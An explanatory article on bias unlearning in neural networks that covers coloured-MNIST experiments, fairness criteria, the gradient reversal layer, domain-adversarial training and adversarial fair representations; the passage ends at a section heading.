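# Bias unlearning in deep networks: from MNIST digits to pixel-level prediction

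## What a biased network is and what removal means

Bias unlearning trains a neural network so that its internal features no longer carry a chosen attribute of the input, such as the colour of a digit or the gender of a face, but remain useful for the task. One reason to do this is that a network may rely on an attribute that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data, and then fail when the correlation no longer holds. Another is that some attributes, such as sex or race, should not influence a decision about a person. The usual method is to train an extra predictor, called an adversary, to recover the attribute from the features, while training the rest of the network to prevent it from succeeding. Much of the early evidence comes from small images of single handwritten digits, and it is not obvious that the method also works for networks that label every pixel of a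 large, varied image.

### Red means zero

If every zero in a digit classifier's training images is red, every seven is blue, and each of the other eight digits has its own colour, the classifier can fit the data perfectly using either shape or colour. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) use this example to explain that many decision boundaries separate the training digits without error, so the data alone cannot determine which one the network learns. The network is more likely to use colour because it is simple to extract, and a network that does so will classify a red seven as a zero.

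The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 grey pixels. The dataset is easy. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the best models get all but a few pathological test images right. So when a network does badly on coloured digits, the reason is not that the handwriting is hard to recognise. Since the original images are grey, researchers who add the colour know exactly how strong the bias is.

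The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image X into features Z, a vector or map of numbers. The task head turns the features into a prediction Ŷ of the true label Y. The bias attribute A, here colour, is what we want to remove. It is spurious if it merely happens to correlate with the label, and protected if it must not influence decisions. An example is bias-aligned if classifying by colour gives the right label, as with a red zero, and bias-conflicting if it gives the wrong one, as with a red seven. The last two terms follow *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which also measured how much damage the correlation does.

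The test set contained every digit in every colour equally often. A network trained on digits without the correlation scored 96.41%. When 95% of the training digits had their class's colour, accuracy was 77.63%; at 99% it was 50.34%, and at 99.5% it was 35.34%. In another experiment, the network had to predict the colour while the digit acted as the bias. The correlation was just as strong, but accuracy barely changed (99.97% against 100%). A correlated attribute seems to do harm only when it is easier to learn than the target. The training curves are consistent with this. The loss on bias-aligned digits fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting ones rose at first and fell only later.

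An ordinary test set would not have revealed this. Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, trained a small convolutional network on strongly coloured digits. The network scored high on test digits coloured the same way and close to chance (10%) on the grey originals. More training data of the same kind would not have helped, because the extra zeros would also have been red.

### Measuring what colour gives away

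Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is before we observe anything related to it. It is defined as H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) and measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Ten equally likely digits have an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. The value falls between three and four because three yes-or-no questions can distinguish eight possibilities and four can distinguish sixteen. If every image showed a zero, the entropy would be 0.

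Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z)

where H(A|Z) is the uncertainty about the attribute that remains once the features are known. The same formula works for any pair of quantities. In the all-red-zeros training set, colour leaves no doubt about the digit, so the mutual information between colour and digit is the full 3.32 bits. In a test set with random colours it is 0. Kim and colleagues define a biased dataset in just this way, with mutual information between attribute and label high in training and about zero in testing.

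Weakening the correlation slightly removes little of the information that colour gives about the digit. If 99% of digits have the colour assigned to their class and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine colours, colour still provides 3.21 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the digit. Li and Vasconcelos divide mutual information by the entropy of the label to get a score between 0 and 1, and this dataset scores about 0.97.

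In the strict sense, removal means that the features Z contain no information about the attribute A, or I(Z;A) = 0, so no classifier can predict the attribute from them better than chance.

### Three aims that come apart

People who try to "remove bias" from a network may want accuracy that holds when the correlation breaks, so that a red seven is still classified as a seven. They may instead want decisions that do not depend on a protected attribute, or features from which no one can recover that attribute. These goals are easy to conflate, and doing so causes much of the confusion about whether debiasing "works".

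Independence of decisions needs a definition, and there are two common ones. *Demographic parity* asks that the prediction be independent of the attribute. In a form that allows for ten digits and ten colours, as in *Classification Utility, Fairness, and Compactness via Tunable Information Bottleneck and Rényi Measures* (2022), it reads:

P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a) = P(Ŷ = ŷ) for all a and ŷ

*Equalized odds*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as a better criterion, asks for the same independence among examples that share a true label:

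P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y) for all a, y and ŷ

Parity and equalized odds can conflict sharply. Parity requires the classifier to answer "zero" as often for red digits as for blue ones. A classifier that reads shape perfectly violates this on the training set of the running example, because all the red digits there are zeros. Hardt and colleagues object that parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever label and attribute correlate. Equalized odds always permits the perfect predictor, but on this training set it also permits the rule "red means zero", which makes no mistakes there and so has none to distribute unequally. The rule fails equalized odds only when the colours are shuffled.

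Hardt and colleagues also explain why withholding the attribute from the model is not enough. Other inputs usually reveal it, which they call redundant encoding. The digit classifier, for example, can detect colour from the pixels without a separate colour label.

If removal makes Z independent of A, then anything computed from Z is also independent of A, so the network satisfies demographic parity whatever task head is used. If Z is independent of A among examples with the same true label, the network satisfies equalized odds. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) sets out both implications and notes that their converses do not hold. For example, suppose one feature records a digit's colour, the others record its shape, and the task head gives the colour feature a weight of zero. On randomly coloured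 digits, this network can be accurate and satisfy both fairness criteria, yet a probe (a new classifier trained on the frozen features) would recover the colour every time.

Removing colour information does not ensure accuracy either. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every image removes all information about colour, but also about the digit. The same problem arises whenever colour and digit coincide exactly in the training set. Any feature that reveals the digit then also reveals the colour, so an encoder that retains no information about colour on that set retains none about the digit.

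Removing bias can reduce accuracy in fairness settings too. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that for a yes-or-no label and two groups, demographic parity requires the groups' error rates to sum to at least the difference between their true rates of "yes". If 60% of one group and 20% of the other have a condition, the error rates must sum to at least 40 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or higher.

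The clearest evidence that a trained network can become accurate without bias removal comes from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). Kirichenko and colleagues sorted MNIST digits into five classes, tied each class to a colour, and scored a small network by its accuracy on the worst combination of class and colour. They then retrained only the last layer on digits with random colours. This raised the score from 0.0% to 77.3% when the tie was perfect, and from 40.8% to 91.6% when it held for 95% of digits, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation. Because the encoder had not changed, its features still contained the colour information behind the original failures, but the last layer no longer relied on it.

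The same retraining worked less well in an experiment on object classes with perfectly correlated spurious features in *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023). It raised accuracy from 49.24% to only 68.12%, against a baseline of 87.75%. Some of the information the task needed had probably never reached the final features. A new head cannot restore it, so there is at least a case for intervening in the encoder.

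The best evidence on decisions about people comes from medicine. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained diagnostic heads on frozen chest X-ray encoders. With one encoder, RAD-DINO, a linear probe identified the patient's sex almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 (0.5 is chance). Yet the underdiagnosis rate, the share of ill patients the model classifies as healthy, hardly differed between the sexes. So features can clearly encode an attribute without a gap in that error rate.

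The results for age were different. When Askari and Golnari erased the demographic information that a linear classifier could read, the excess underdiagnosis of patients under 40 fell from 0.167 to 0.054 on the BiomedCLIP encoder and from 0.136 to 0.101 on the RAD-DINO encoder. These figures come from three training runs. The gap shrank more on the encoder that retained less age information, which suggests that encoding mattered for this gap. For patients aged 80 and over, the BiomedCLIP gap changed sign, from −0.027 to +0.035. A nonlinear probe could still read sex at 0.994 on RAD-DINO after the erasure, so the method fell well short of removing demographic information, even though it narrowed the gap for patients under 40.

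The link looks stronger across many models. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.82 between how well age could be predicted from a model's features and how unequally the model treated age groups when predicting that an X-ray had no findings. The same paper notes that a model may encode an attribute without using it, and a correlation across models can't show which ones use it. Encoding therefore seems to be a reasonable warning sign, but a poor substitute for measuring error rates.

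Petersen and colleagues go further and argue that removal can be unfair. If the sick patients in one group tend to be more severely ill than those in another, making the features look alike across groups requires the encoder to give the same features to patients from different groups whose illness differs in severity. They conclude that features that look alike across groups are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for fairness in medical imaging.

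### One label or a million

The networks described so far give one output per image. In dense prediction, a network gives an output for every pixel. In semantic segmentation the output is a class, such as road or pedestrian, and in depth estimation it is a distance. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels therefore needs a million outputs, and the features usually form a spatial map instead of a single vector.

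The correct output may itself reveal the attribute. Petersen and colleagues give the example of organs whose size and shape vary with age or sex. An accurate outline of such an organ is evidence about the patient's group, and so are any features good enough to produce the outline. They also simulated labels whose frequencies differed between two groups and tried to guess the group from the labels alone. The more labels each example had, the easier the group was to guess. A single digit label carries at most 3.32 bits of information, whereas a full segmentation mask can carry far more, so removing all information about the group from the features may reduce accuracy.

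### The other "unlearning"

Machine unlearning usually means removing the influence of particular training examples, rather than removing a bias. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015, and much of the early work responded to privacy law, which lets people withdraw their data after a model has trained on it. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define the goal as an updated model that is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained from scratch on the training set D without the forget set F, the examples to be removed. Full retraining meets that standard but takes a lot of computation, so Bourtoule and Chandrasekaran (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, limit in advance how much each data point can influence training. On one dataset, their scheme handled deletions 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch.

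If a contributor to the digit collection withdraws fifty images of red zeros, perfect machine unlearning produces the same classifier as training without those images. Thousands of other red zeros remain in the training data, so that classifier still associates red with zero.

Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Yoon and colleagues, writing about language models, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting specified data and use other names for other kinds of forgetting. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, would instead call the deletion of given examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Their standard of success is a model that never saw any instance of that concept or behaviour. Colour fits that standard awkwardly because the examples that teach "red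 means zero" are the bias-aligned ones, which make up the entire training set in the running example.

Bias unlearning keeps all the examples and changes the training objective. Kim and colleagues add a penalty proportional to I(Z;A) to the ordinary classification loss. They reason that if the encoder extracts nothing about colour, the task head in effect receives unbiased data. Computing I(Z;A) requires the probability of each colour given the features, which is intractable for a deep network, so they train an adversary to approximate it.

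## The gradient reversal layer and its first tests on digits

The kind of adversary that Kim and colleagues use comes from work unrelated to bias. In *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, Schmidhuber (1992) wanted a network to describe each input with statistically independent features, so that none repeats what the others convey. He had set out the method, predictability minimization, in a longer 1991 report. Each feature has its own predictor, a small network that estimates it from all the others. Training adjusts the predictors to reduce their squared error and the encoder, which produces the features, to increase it. If two features both record whether an image is bright, the predictors can recover each from the other, and training pushes the encoder to make them differ.

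The method is limited by the quality of its predictors. Suppose one feature equals 1 exactly when one of two other features, but not both, equals 1. Schmidhuber points out that a linear predictor cannot detect this relationship, so the encoder gets no signal to remove it. In many of his experiments, predictors with a hidden layer gave better results. Later adversaries have the same limit, since training can only remove information that the adversary can detect.

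Schmidhuber tried training the predictors for five passes through the data before each change to the encoder, and also tried updating both at once. Both sides share one error function, so a single backward pass computes the gradient (how the error changes with each weight) for both. The rest, he wrote, is "just a matter of flipping signs". He warned that simultaneous updates could be unstable, because each side keeps changing the function the other follows. They caused no major problems in his small experiments, where the predictors learned ten times faster than the encoder.

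### What a perfect adversary would measure

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) made opposed training widely known. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real. Training makes the discriminator more accurate and the generator better at producing images that the discriminator misjudges. Each generator step follows one or more discriminator steps.

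Goodfellow and colleagues proved that against the best possible discriminator, the generator reaches its optimum only when its images have the same distribution as the real ones. Similar reasoning applies to features. Suppose the adversary's loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true attribute value. No adversary can then have an average loss below the remaining uncertainty H(A|Z), and because H(A) is fixed, an encoder that raises this minimum lowers the mutual information. An actual adversary is worse than the best possible one, so its loss gives only a bound:

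I(Z;A) ≥ H(A) − average adversary loss, in bits

With two equally common attribute values, H(A) is 1 bit, so an adversary loss of 0.4 bits means the features carry at least 0.6 bits of information about the attribute. We can conclude very little from a loss of 1 bit, the chance level, because a stronger adversary might still find information about the attribute. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not apply to practical networks.

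Researchers dispute how new this was. Goodfellow and colleagues named predictability minimization as the most relevant earlier work, but described it as "only a regularizer", an extra term that accompanies some other task. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, replied that it was a pure minimax game, in which one network minimizes exactly what the other maximizes. The 1992 paper supports him on this point, since its experiments used no other objective. But "regularizer" does fit the method that came next, because its adversary accompanies an ordinary classification task.

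### Adapting a classifier to a new kind of image

In September 2014, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) attached an adversary to the features of an image classifier in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Their aim was domain adaptation, not fairness. They had labelled images from a source domain, such as computer-generated digits, and unlabelled images from a target domain, such as photographs of house numbers, and they wanted a classifier that worked on the target domain. The adversary is trained to predict from the features which domain an image came from, so domain has the same role here as colour in the coloured digits.

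The motivation comes from a theoretical bound on the error in the target domain:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d(S,T) + C

The distance d(S,T) is large if some classifier from a given family can easily distinguish source features from target features. C is small only if a single classifier could do well on both domains. Training the encoder against an adversary is meant to shrink d(S,T) while the task loss keeps the source error low. Neither loss controls C, which also depends on the features. For example, an encoder could make the two domains indistinguishable by placing target 7s among source 1s. The distance would then be zero, but every target 7 would get the wrong label.

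Another group independently developed a very similar idea for networks with a single hidden layer, and the two groups wrote a journal paper together, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015). They tested the single-hidden-layer version on product reviews, training on reviews of one type of product, such as books, and testing on another, such as kitchen appliances. They calculated a probability of 0.87 that the adversarial network was significantly better than an ordinary one. But averaged over the twelve transfers they list, accuracy was barely higher, at 76.3% with the adversary and 76.1% without it.

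Ganin and colleagues also measured how easily new linear classifiers could tell the domains apart, and found that adversarial training made this harder. A different method, which learns features by reconstructing corrupted inputs, made the domains easier to tell apart and still helped with transfer. This shows that features can transfer well without hiding the domain. The result is consistent with the theory, which only limits how large the target error can be, though Ganin and colleagues remark on an apparent contradiction.

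### The objective and the layer

Write θₑ, θₜ and θₐ for the weights of the encoder, the task head and the adversary. Lₜ is the task loss on one image and Lₐ is the adversary's loss. Each image has a domain label d, which is 0 for source and 1 for target. The objective is

E(θₑ, θₜ, θₐ) = Σ Lₜ (over images with d = 0) − λ Σ Lₐ (over all images)

The task loss covers only source images because only they have class labels. The adversary's loss has to cover both domains, since an adversary trained only on source images could predict "source" every time. The parameter λ sets how heavily removing domain information is weighted relative to the task.

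Training looks for a saddle point, where E is at a minimum with respect to the encoder and the task head, and at a maximum with respect to the adversary. Because Lₐ enters with a minus sign, maximizing E over θₐ means minimizing the adversary's own loss. With a learning rate μ, the three updates are:

θₑ ← θₑ − μ (∂Lₜ/∂θₑ − λ ∂Lₐ/∂θₑ)

θₜ ← θₜ − μ ∂Lₜ/∂θₜ

θₐ ← θₐ − μ ∂Lₐ/∂θₐ

The three updates are ordinary gradient descent, except for the minus sign in front of λ in the first. With a plus sign, training would help the adversary by making the features of the two domains easier to tell apart.

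Standard software computes gradients by passing them backwards from layer to layer, and it has no built-in way to flip the sign for one part of a network only. Ganin and Lempitsky's solution was the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary and follows two rules:

forward: R(z) = z

backward: dR/dz = −λI

where I is the identity matrix. On the way forward, the adversary receives the features unchanged. On the way back, the adversary's weights get their normal gradient, and the layer then multiplies the gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. No real function satisfies both rules, since the derivative of R(z) = z is I, so Ganin and Lempitsky call R a "pseudo-function". The layer has no weights to train and takes only a few lines of code.

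The gradient reversal layer also removes the need for alternating updates, because one forward and one backward pass update all three parts. This convenience helps explain why the layer is still used. For instance, *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies it to a text classifier to remove demographic information, and notes that the method needs no alternating steps.

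### One update by hand

A very small network is enough to see what the sign change does. Let a digit's shape be s = +1 or −1 and its colour c = +1 or −1. Shape is the label and colour is the attribute to remove. Unlike in domain adaptation, every example here has both labels, as it does in bias unlearning. The encoder outputs a single feature,

z = 0.5s + 0.5c

so it relies equally on shape and colour. The task head and the adversary are both logistic classifiers with a weight of 1. With σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the losses and their gradients are:

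Lₜ = log(1 + e^(−sz)), ∂Lₜ/∂z = −s σ(−sz)

Lₐ = log(1 + e^(−cz)), ∂Lₐ/∂z = −c σ(−cz)

Set λ = 1 and the learning rate to 0.1.

On a bias-aligned example, s = c = 1 and z = 1. Both gradients are −σ(−1), or about −0.27. The reversal layer changes the adversary's gradient to +0.27, so the two cancel and the encoder does not change.

On a bias-conflicting example, s = 1, c = −1 and z = 0. The task gradient is −0.5 and the adversary's is +0.5. Reversal changes the adversary's gradient to −0.5, so the total is −1. Each encoder weight's gradient is this total times the weight's input, which gives −1 × 1 = −1 for shape and −1 × (−1) = +1 for colour. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the shape weight rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the colour weight falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The weights of the two heads don't change in this step because z is 0.

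The task loss alone would also have moved the encoder in the right direction on the conflicting example, to a shape weight of 0.55 and a colour weight of 0.45. But each aligned example would raise both weights by about 0.027. If 95% of examples are aligned, the average first step without an adversary adds 0.028 to the shape weight and 0.023 to the colour weight, so reliance on colour grows almost as fast as reliance on shape. With the adversary, the average step is +0.005 for shape and −0.005 for colour, because the adversary cancels the push from the aligned examples and doubles the push from the conflicting ones. All of the encoder's progress in this network therefore comes from the conflicting 5%, and without those examples its weights would never change.

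If λ is too large, the encoder loses shape information along with colour. At λ = 2, the reversed gradient on an aligned example outweighs the task gradient, and both weights fall to 0.473.

A high adversary loss also doesn't always mean that the information is gone. Suppose the encoder had reached z = −c while the adversary's weight was still 1. The adversary would get the colour wrong on every example, although a new classifier with a weight of −1 would make no errors. The loss is informative only if the adversary adapts quickly enough to changes in the encoder, which makes the instability that Schmidhuber described a practical concern.

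### Raising λ from 0 to 1

At the start of training, the adversary has learned nothing, so its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore began with λ at 0 and raised it according to

λ(p) = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. λ is already 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.76 after a fifth. By the halfway point it is 0.99, so in effect the second half runs at full strength. They did not tune the schedule. Others have nonetheless kept it: *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) uses the same formula for brain scans, and *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models* (2026) follows it to make audio features less informative about which model generated a clip.

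Inside the reversal layer, λ scales only the gradient that reaches the encoder. If λ multiplies the whole adversary loss instead, a small λ also slows the adversary's learning when the adversary most needs to learn. The journal paper's general equations use this second form, but in the image experiments Ganin and colleagues applied the λ schedule only to the encoder and kept the adversary's own factor at 1, so that the adversary would train as fast as the task head.

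A different problem arises when the adversary becomes too good. If it gives the true domain a probability of q, the gradient at its output has size 1 − q. At q = 0.99 that is only 0.01, so the encoder gets a weak training signal when the domain is easiest to identify. Goodfellow and colleagues had the same problem early in training, when the discriminator rejects generated images with high confidence, so they gave the generator a different loss with stronger gradients. The equivalent change here is to train the encoder with the domain labels swapped, which gives a gradient of size q, or 0.99 in this example. Ganin and Lempitsky also tried this and saw no significant improvement.

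It is still unclear whether a reversal layer is better than alternating between training the classifier and training the main network. In experiments on language models, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) found that alternating worked better. Its explanation is that when one part needs a larger gradient, the other needs a smaller one. This seems plausible, because an accurate classifier needs only small corrections, while its accuracy is a sign that the main network needs a large one. A reversal layer sends both parts the same gradient, apart from the factor −λ.

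Choosing the final strength of λ is harder than choosing the schedule, since in domain adaptation there are no target labels to check against. Ganin and Lempitsky suggest checking that the error on source images is low and the adversary's error is high. For the product reviews, Ganin and colleagues used a more careful check. They trained a classifier, used it to label the target reviews, trained a second classifier on those labels, and tested the second one on source reviews whose true labels they knew. They chose the settings that produced the fewest errors on this test.

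### The digit experiments

For the first image test, Ganin and Lempitsky made a new dataset, MNIST-M. They combined patches from colour photographs with MNIST digits by taking the absolute difference between the two images at each pixel, separately for red, green and blue. This leaves the photograph unchanged where the digit image is black and inverts its colours where the digit image is white. People can still read the digits easily, but they look very different from the training examples of a network trained on white strokes over a plain black background.

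The training batches were half labelled MNIST digits and half unlabelled MNIST-M images. The adversary had one hidden layer of 100 units. Without adaptation, the network classified 57.5% of MNIST-M digits correctly. With the reversal layer, it reached 81.5%. A network trained on labelled MNIST-M images scored 98.9%, so adaptation closed about 58% of the gap. Subspace alignment, an earlier method that maps the features of one domain onto those of the other after training, reached 60.8%.

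Other tests used SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers that are far more varied and cluttered than MNIST digits. Adaptation raised the MNIST accuracy of a network trained on SVHN from 59.2% to 71.1%, still far below the 99.5% reached by training on MNIST itself. Adaptation failed in the opposite direction, from MNIST to SVHN. Ganin and colleagues put the unadapted network's accuracy at about 25%, and the adversary did not improve it.

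The 2015 conference version of *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* reports different accuracies from the 2014 preprint, and the journal paper repeats the conference version's numbers. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy without adaptation, then with adaptation, and then, in brackets, the accuracy of a network trained on labelled target images.

| Transfer | 2014 preprint | 2015 conference and journal versions |
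|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 57.5, 81.5 (98.9) | 52.3, 76.7 (96.0) |
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.2, 71.1 (99.5) | 54.9, 73.9 (99.4) |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7, 90.5 (92.4) | 86.7, 91.1 (92.2) |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 74.0, 88.7 (99.9) | 79.0, 88.7 (99.8) |
| MNIST to SVHN | no improvement | no improvement on about 25 |

For MNIST-M, all three accuracies are lower in the later versions than in the preprint, but the gain from adaptation is about 24 percentage points in both. (The journal paper reports that this closed 52.9% of the gap, but its own accuracies give 55.8%.) The gain from SVHN to MNIST changes more, from 12 points in the preprint to 19 in the later versions. Neither version reports how much the digit results vary between training runs, so differences of a few points may not be meaningful. The large improvement on MNIST-M and the failure to adapt from MNIST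 to SVHN appear in both.

Ganin and Lempitsky attribute the failure to the difference in variety between the two datasets. SVHN contains many fonts, colours and backgrounds, and a network trained on it produces features for the two datasets that overlap considerably even before adaptation. A network trained on MNIST produces features that keep the two datasets well apart. The adversary can push the two groups together, but nothing in its loss requires photographed sevens to be grouped with MNIST sevens, and the task loss cannot help because the photographs have no class labels. In this case, the term C in the bound stays large.

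*MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying the risk of mass shootings, came to a similar view of when the method can help. It tested transfer to a database in which most of the recorded features are unknown. According to the paper, gradient reversal needs some part of the features that looks the same in both domains and still predicts the label. Gradient reversal was the only adaptation method tested that gave any useful signal, though it still missed more than half of the highest-risk incidents, a result the paper calls "positive but modest".

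Reusing the method for bias unlearning only requires replacing the domain label with the bias attribute, which researchers soon did with protected attributes. The MNIST-M result is encouraging, but it comes from an unusually favourable case. MNIST-M contains the same ten digits as MNIST on new backgrounds. Knowing the domain therefore tells us essentially nothing about the digit, so an encoder can discard the background entirely and still keep the full shape. The adversary also receives examples of both kinds of background throughout training. In the training set where every zero is red, an encoder cannot separate colour from digit in this way, because no zero has any other colour.

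## Adversaries for fair representations

Researchers tried to keep protected attributes out of a model's features before they used adversaries to do it. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) wanted features that describe people as fully as possible while concealing who belongs to a protected group. They represented each person as a set of probabilities, one for each of a fixed number of clusters. Training pushes the average probability of each cluster to be about the same inside and outside the protected group, so that a person's cluster gives no information about whether they belong to it.

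Group membership can still be predictable when the groups' averages are equal. Suppose half the women have a probability of 0 for some cluster and the other half have a probability of 1, while every man has 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but anyone with exactly 0.5 is a man. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) pointed out this weakness in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* and found signs of it in practice. On Adult, a dataset of 45,222 US census records, a random forest (a nonlinear classifier) could still predict the protected attribute from the cluster features. An adversary is attractive here because it can learn to use any difference between the groups that its architecture can represent, so nobody has to decide in advance which statistic to equalize.

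### A loss with three parts

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied adversarial training to protected attributes. They credit Ganin and colleagues' work on domain adaptation and treat groups of people the way that work treated domains. Their paper appeared in November 2015, three years before Kim and colleagues unlearned colour from MNIST digits. The coloured digits were a simpler test of a method that researchers had already tried on census and hospital records.

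The loss is

L = α C(X,Z) + β D(A,Z) + γ E(Y,Z)

C is the reconstruction error: a decoder tries to rebuild the input X from the features Z, and C is its average squared error. E is the cross-entropy of the task head. D measures how much the features depend on the attribute:

D = average of [A log q + (1 − A) log(1 − q)]

where q is the probability that the adversary gives to A = 1. This is the adversary's cross-entropy with a minus sign, so D rises towards 0 as the adversary improves. Training adjusts the adversary to maximize L and everything else to minimize it.

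The loss includes the other two terms because constant features would minimize D. Edwards and Storkey suggest setting α to 0 if nobody will reuse the features for another task, and dropping E if there is no label to predict. Only E depends on labels, so records without them can still train the rest of the network.

Edwards and Storkey strictly alternated updates instead of using a gradient reversal layer. One batch of examples updates the adversary, and the next updates the encoder, decoder and task head. They found that it sometimes helped to keep either side from getting too far ahead by pausing the adversary when its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90%, and pausing the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below one such as 60%. Their printed pseudo-code mixes up the symbols for the two sets of weights, so an implementation should follow the equations.

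### Why a weak adversary implies fair decisions

Edwards and Storkey measure unfairness by *discrimination*, the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. For a task head g that outputs 0 or 1,

disc(g) = |average of g(Z) where A = 0 − average of g(Z) where A = 1|

Zero discrimination is demographic parity. Now take a family of classifiers that includes g and also includes the opposite of each of its members. The *H-divergence* of the two groups is twice the largest difference that any classifier h in the family can produce:

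d = 2 × max over h of |average of h(Z) where A = 0 − average of h(Z) where A = 1|

The maximum is taken over a family that includes g, so g's difference cannot exceed it. Hence disc(g) ≤ ½ d, which completes the proof. If the best classifier in the family predicts "man" for 60% of men and 52% of women, no task head in the family can favour either sex by more than 8 percentage points.

The guarantee depends on the best classifier in the family, which training may not find. The bound does not cover a task head from outside the family, such as a deep network when the adversary was linear. It applies to the people in the sample, and extending it to new people requires an extra term that shrinks as the sample grows.

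### Census and hospital records

The task in the Adult experiment was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute was gender. Each record had 102 input attributes. The Diabetes experiment used about 100,000 US hospital records with 235 attributes to predict whether a patient would return to hospital. The protected attribute was race, which Edwards and Storkey reduced to Caucasian or not.

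They compared their method with Zemel and colleagues' cluster-based method. For each method they trained 100 models with randomly chosen settings and picked the one with the highest validation score, defined as accuracy minus t times discrimination. They varied t from 0, where only accuracy counts, to 3, and repeated the procedure on five random splits of the data.

The adversarial method had the better average test score at every value of t on both datasets. The difference was statistically significant for most values of t on Adult, and for t up to about 2 on Diabetes. Increasing the weight of the adversary's term relative to the task lowered discrimination roughly in proportion, until further increases had little effect. This is good evidence that an adversary outperforms fair clustering, but the comparison used only five splits, and the scores measure only decisions, not whether a new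 classifier could have recovered gender or race from the features.

### Text on photographs

Edwards and Storkey also used the method to remove private information from images. They took 10,168 photographs of faces, shrank them to 100 by 80 pixels in greyscale, and printed text at a random position on half of the training images. The attribute to remove was whether an image contained text. There was no label to predict, and the adversary's input was the reconstructed image instead of hidden features.

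The network worked on patches of 5 by 5 pixels. A small classifier estimated how likely a patch was to contain text. If the estimate was above 0.7, an autoencoder redrew the patch. Otherwise, the network copied it unchanged. The adversary evaluated the whole image. Training never used the same photograph with and without text. The 200 validation photographs did come in such pairs, but they were used only to choose the settings.

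The restored faces looked plausible, but zooming in revealed flaws. The evidence is mostly visual and comes from a test set of 49 photographs. The experiment is an early case of adversarial removal with an output at every pixel, but the task was relatively easy because the text covers a small area and most patches can stay unchanged. Gender affects much more of a face, and Edwards and Storkey described removing it as a harder problem for future work.

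### A kernel penalty in place of the adversary

Louizos and colleagues published their alternative in the same month. Their network is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each input into random features and reconstructs the input from them. The decoder receives the protected attribute separately, so the features do not have to carry it. Information about the attribute can still leak into the features when it correlates with the label, and a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is meant to remove that information.

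MMD compares the groups through a similarity function, or kernel, such as k(z,z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²):

MMD = average k within group 0 + average k within group 1 − 2 × average k between the groups

If the groups have the same distribution, pairs from different groups are on average as similar as pairs from the same group, and the MMD is 0. In the cluster example, where women have 0 or 1 and men have 0.5, the average similarity is about 0.68 among the women, 1 among the men and 0.78 between the two groups. The MMD is therefore about 0.13, even though the two groups have the same mean. With a Gaussian kernel like this one and unlimited data, only identical distributions give an MMD of exactly 0.

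As early as 2015, one method did best at making fair decisions and another at removing the sensitive attribute from the features. On Adult, Zemel and colleagues' clusters had the best combination of accuracy and low discrimination, but the autoencoder removed more of the attribute. (The paper's text gives that attribute as age, but its plots show men and women.)

Two further experiments treated the attribute as a nuisance. On the product reviews that Ganin and colleagues had used, the autoencoder was more accurate than their adversarial network in 9 of 12 transfers and about equal in the other three. New classifiers identified the type of product with 53% to 60% accuracy, where chance was 50%. On photographs of 38 people under five lighting directions, the penalty and the autoencoder together raised accuracy in identifying the person from 78% to about 85%. Accuracy in identifying the lighting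 fell from 96% to about 50%, so much of the lighting information remained.

A kernel penalty avoids the instability of training two networks against each other, but it requires choosing a kernel. Edwards and Storkey wrote that it was not yet clear when to prefer a kernel penalty to an adversary, and researchers have since developed other kernel penalties.

### Choosing the adversary's examples

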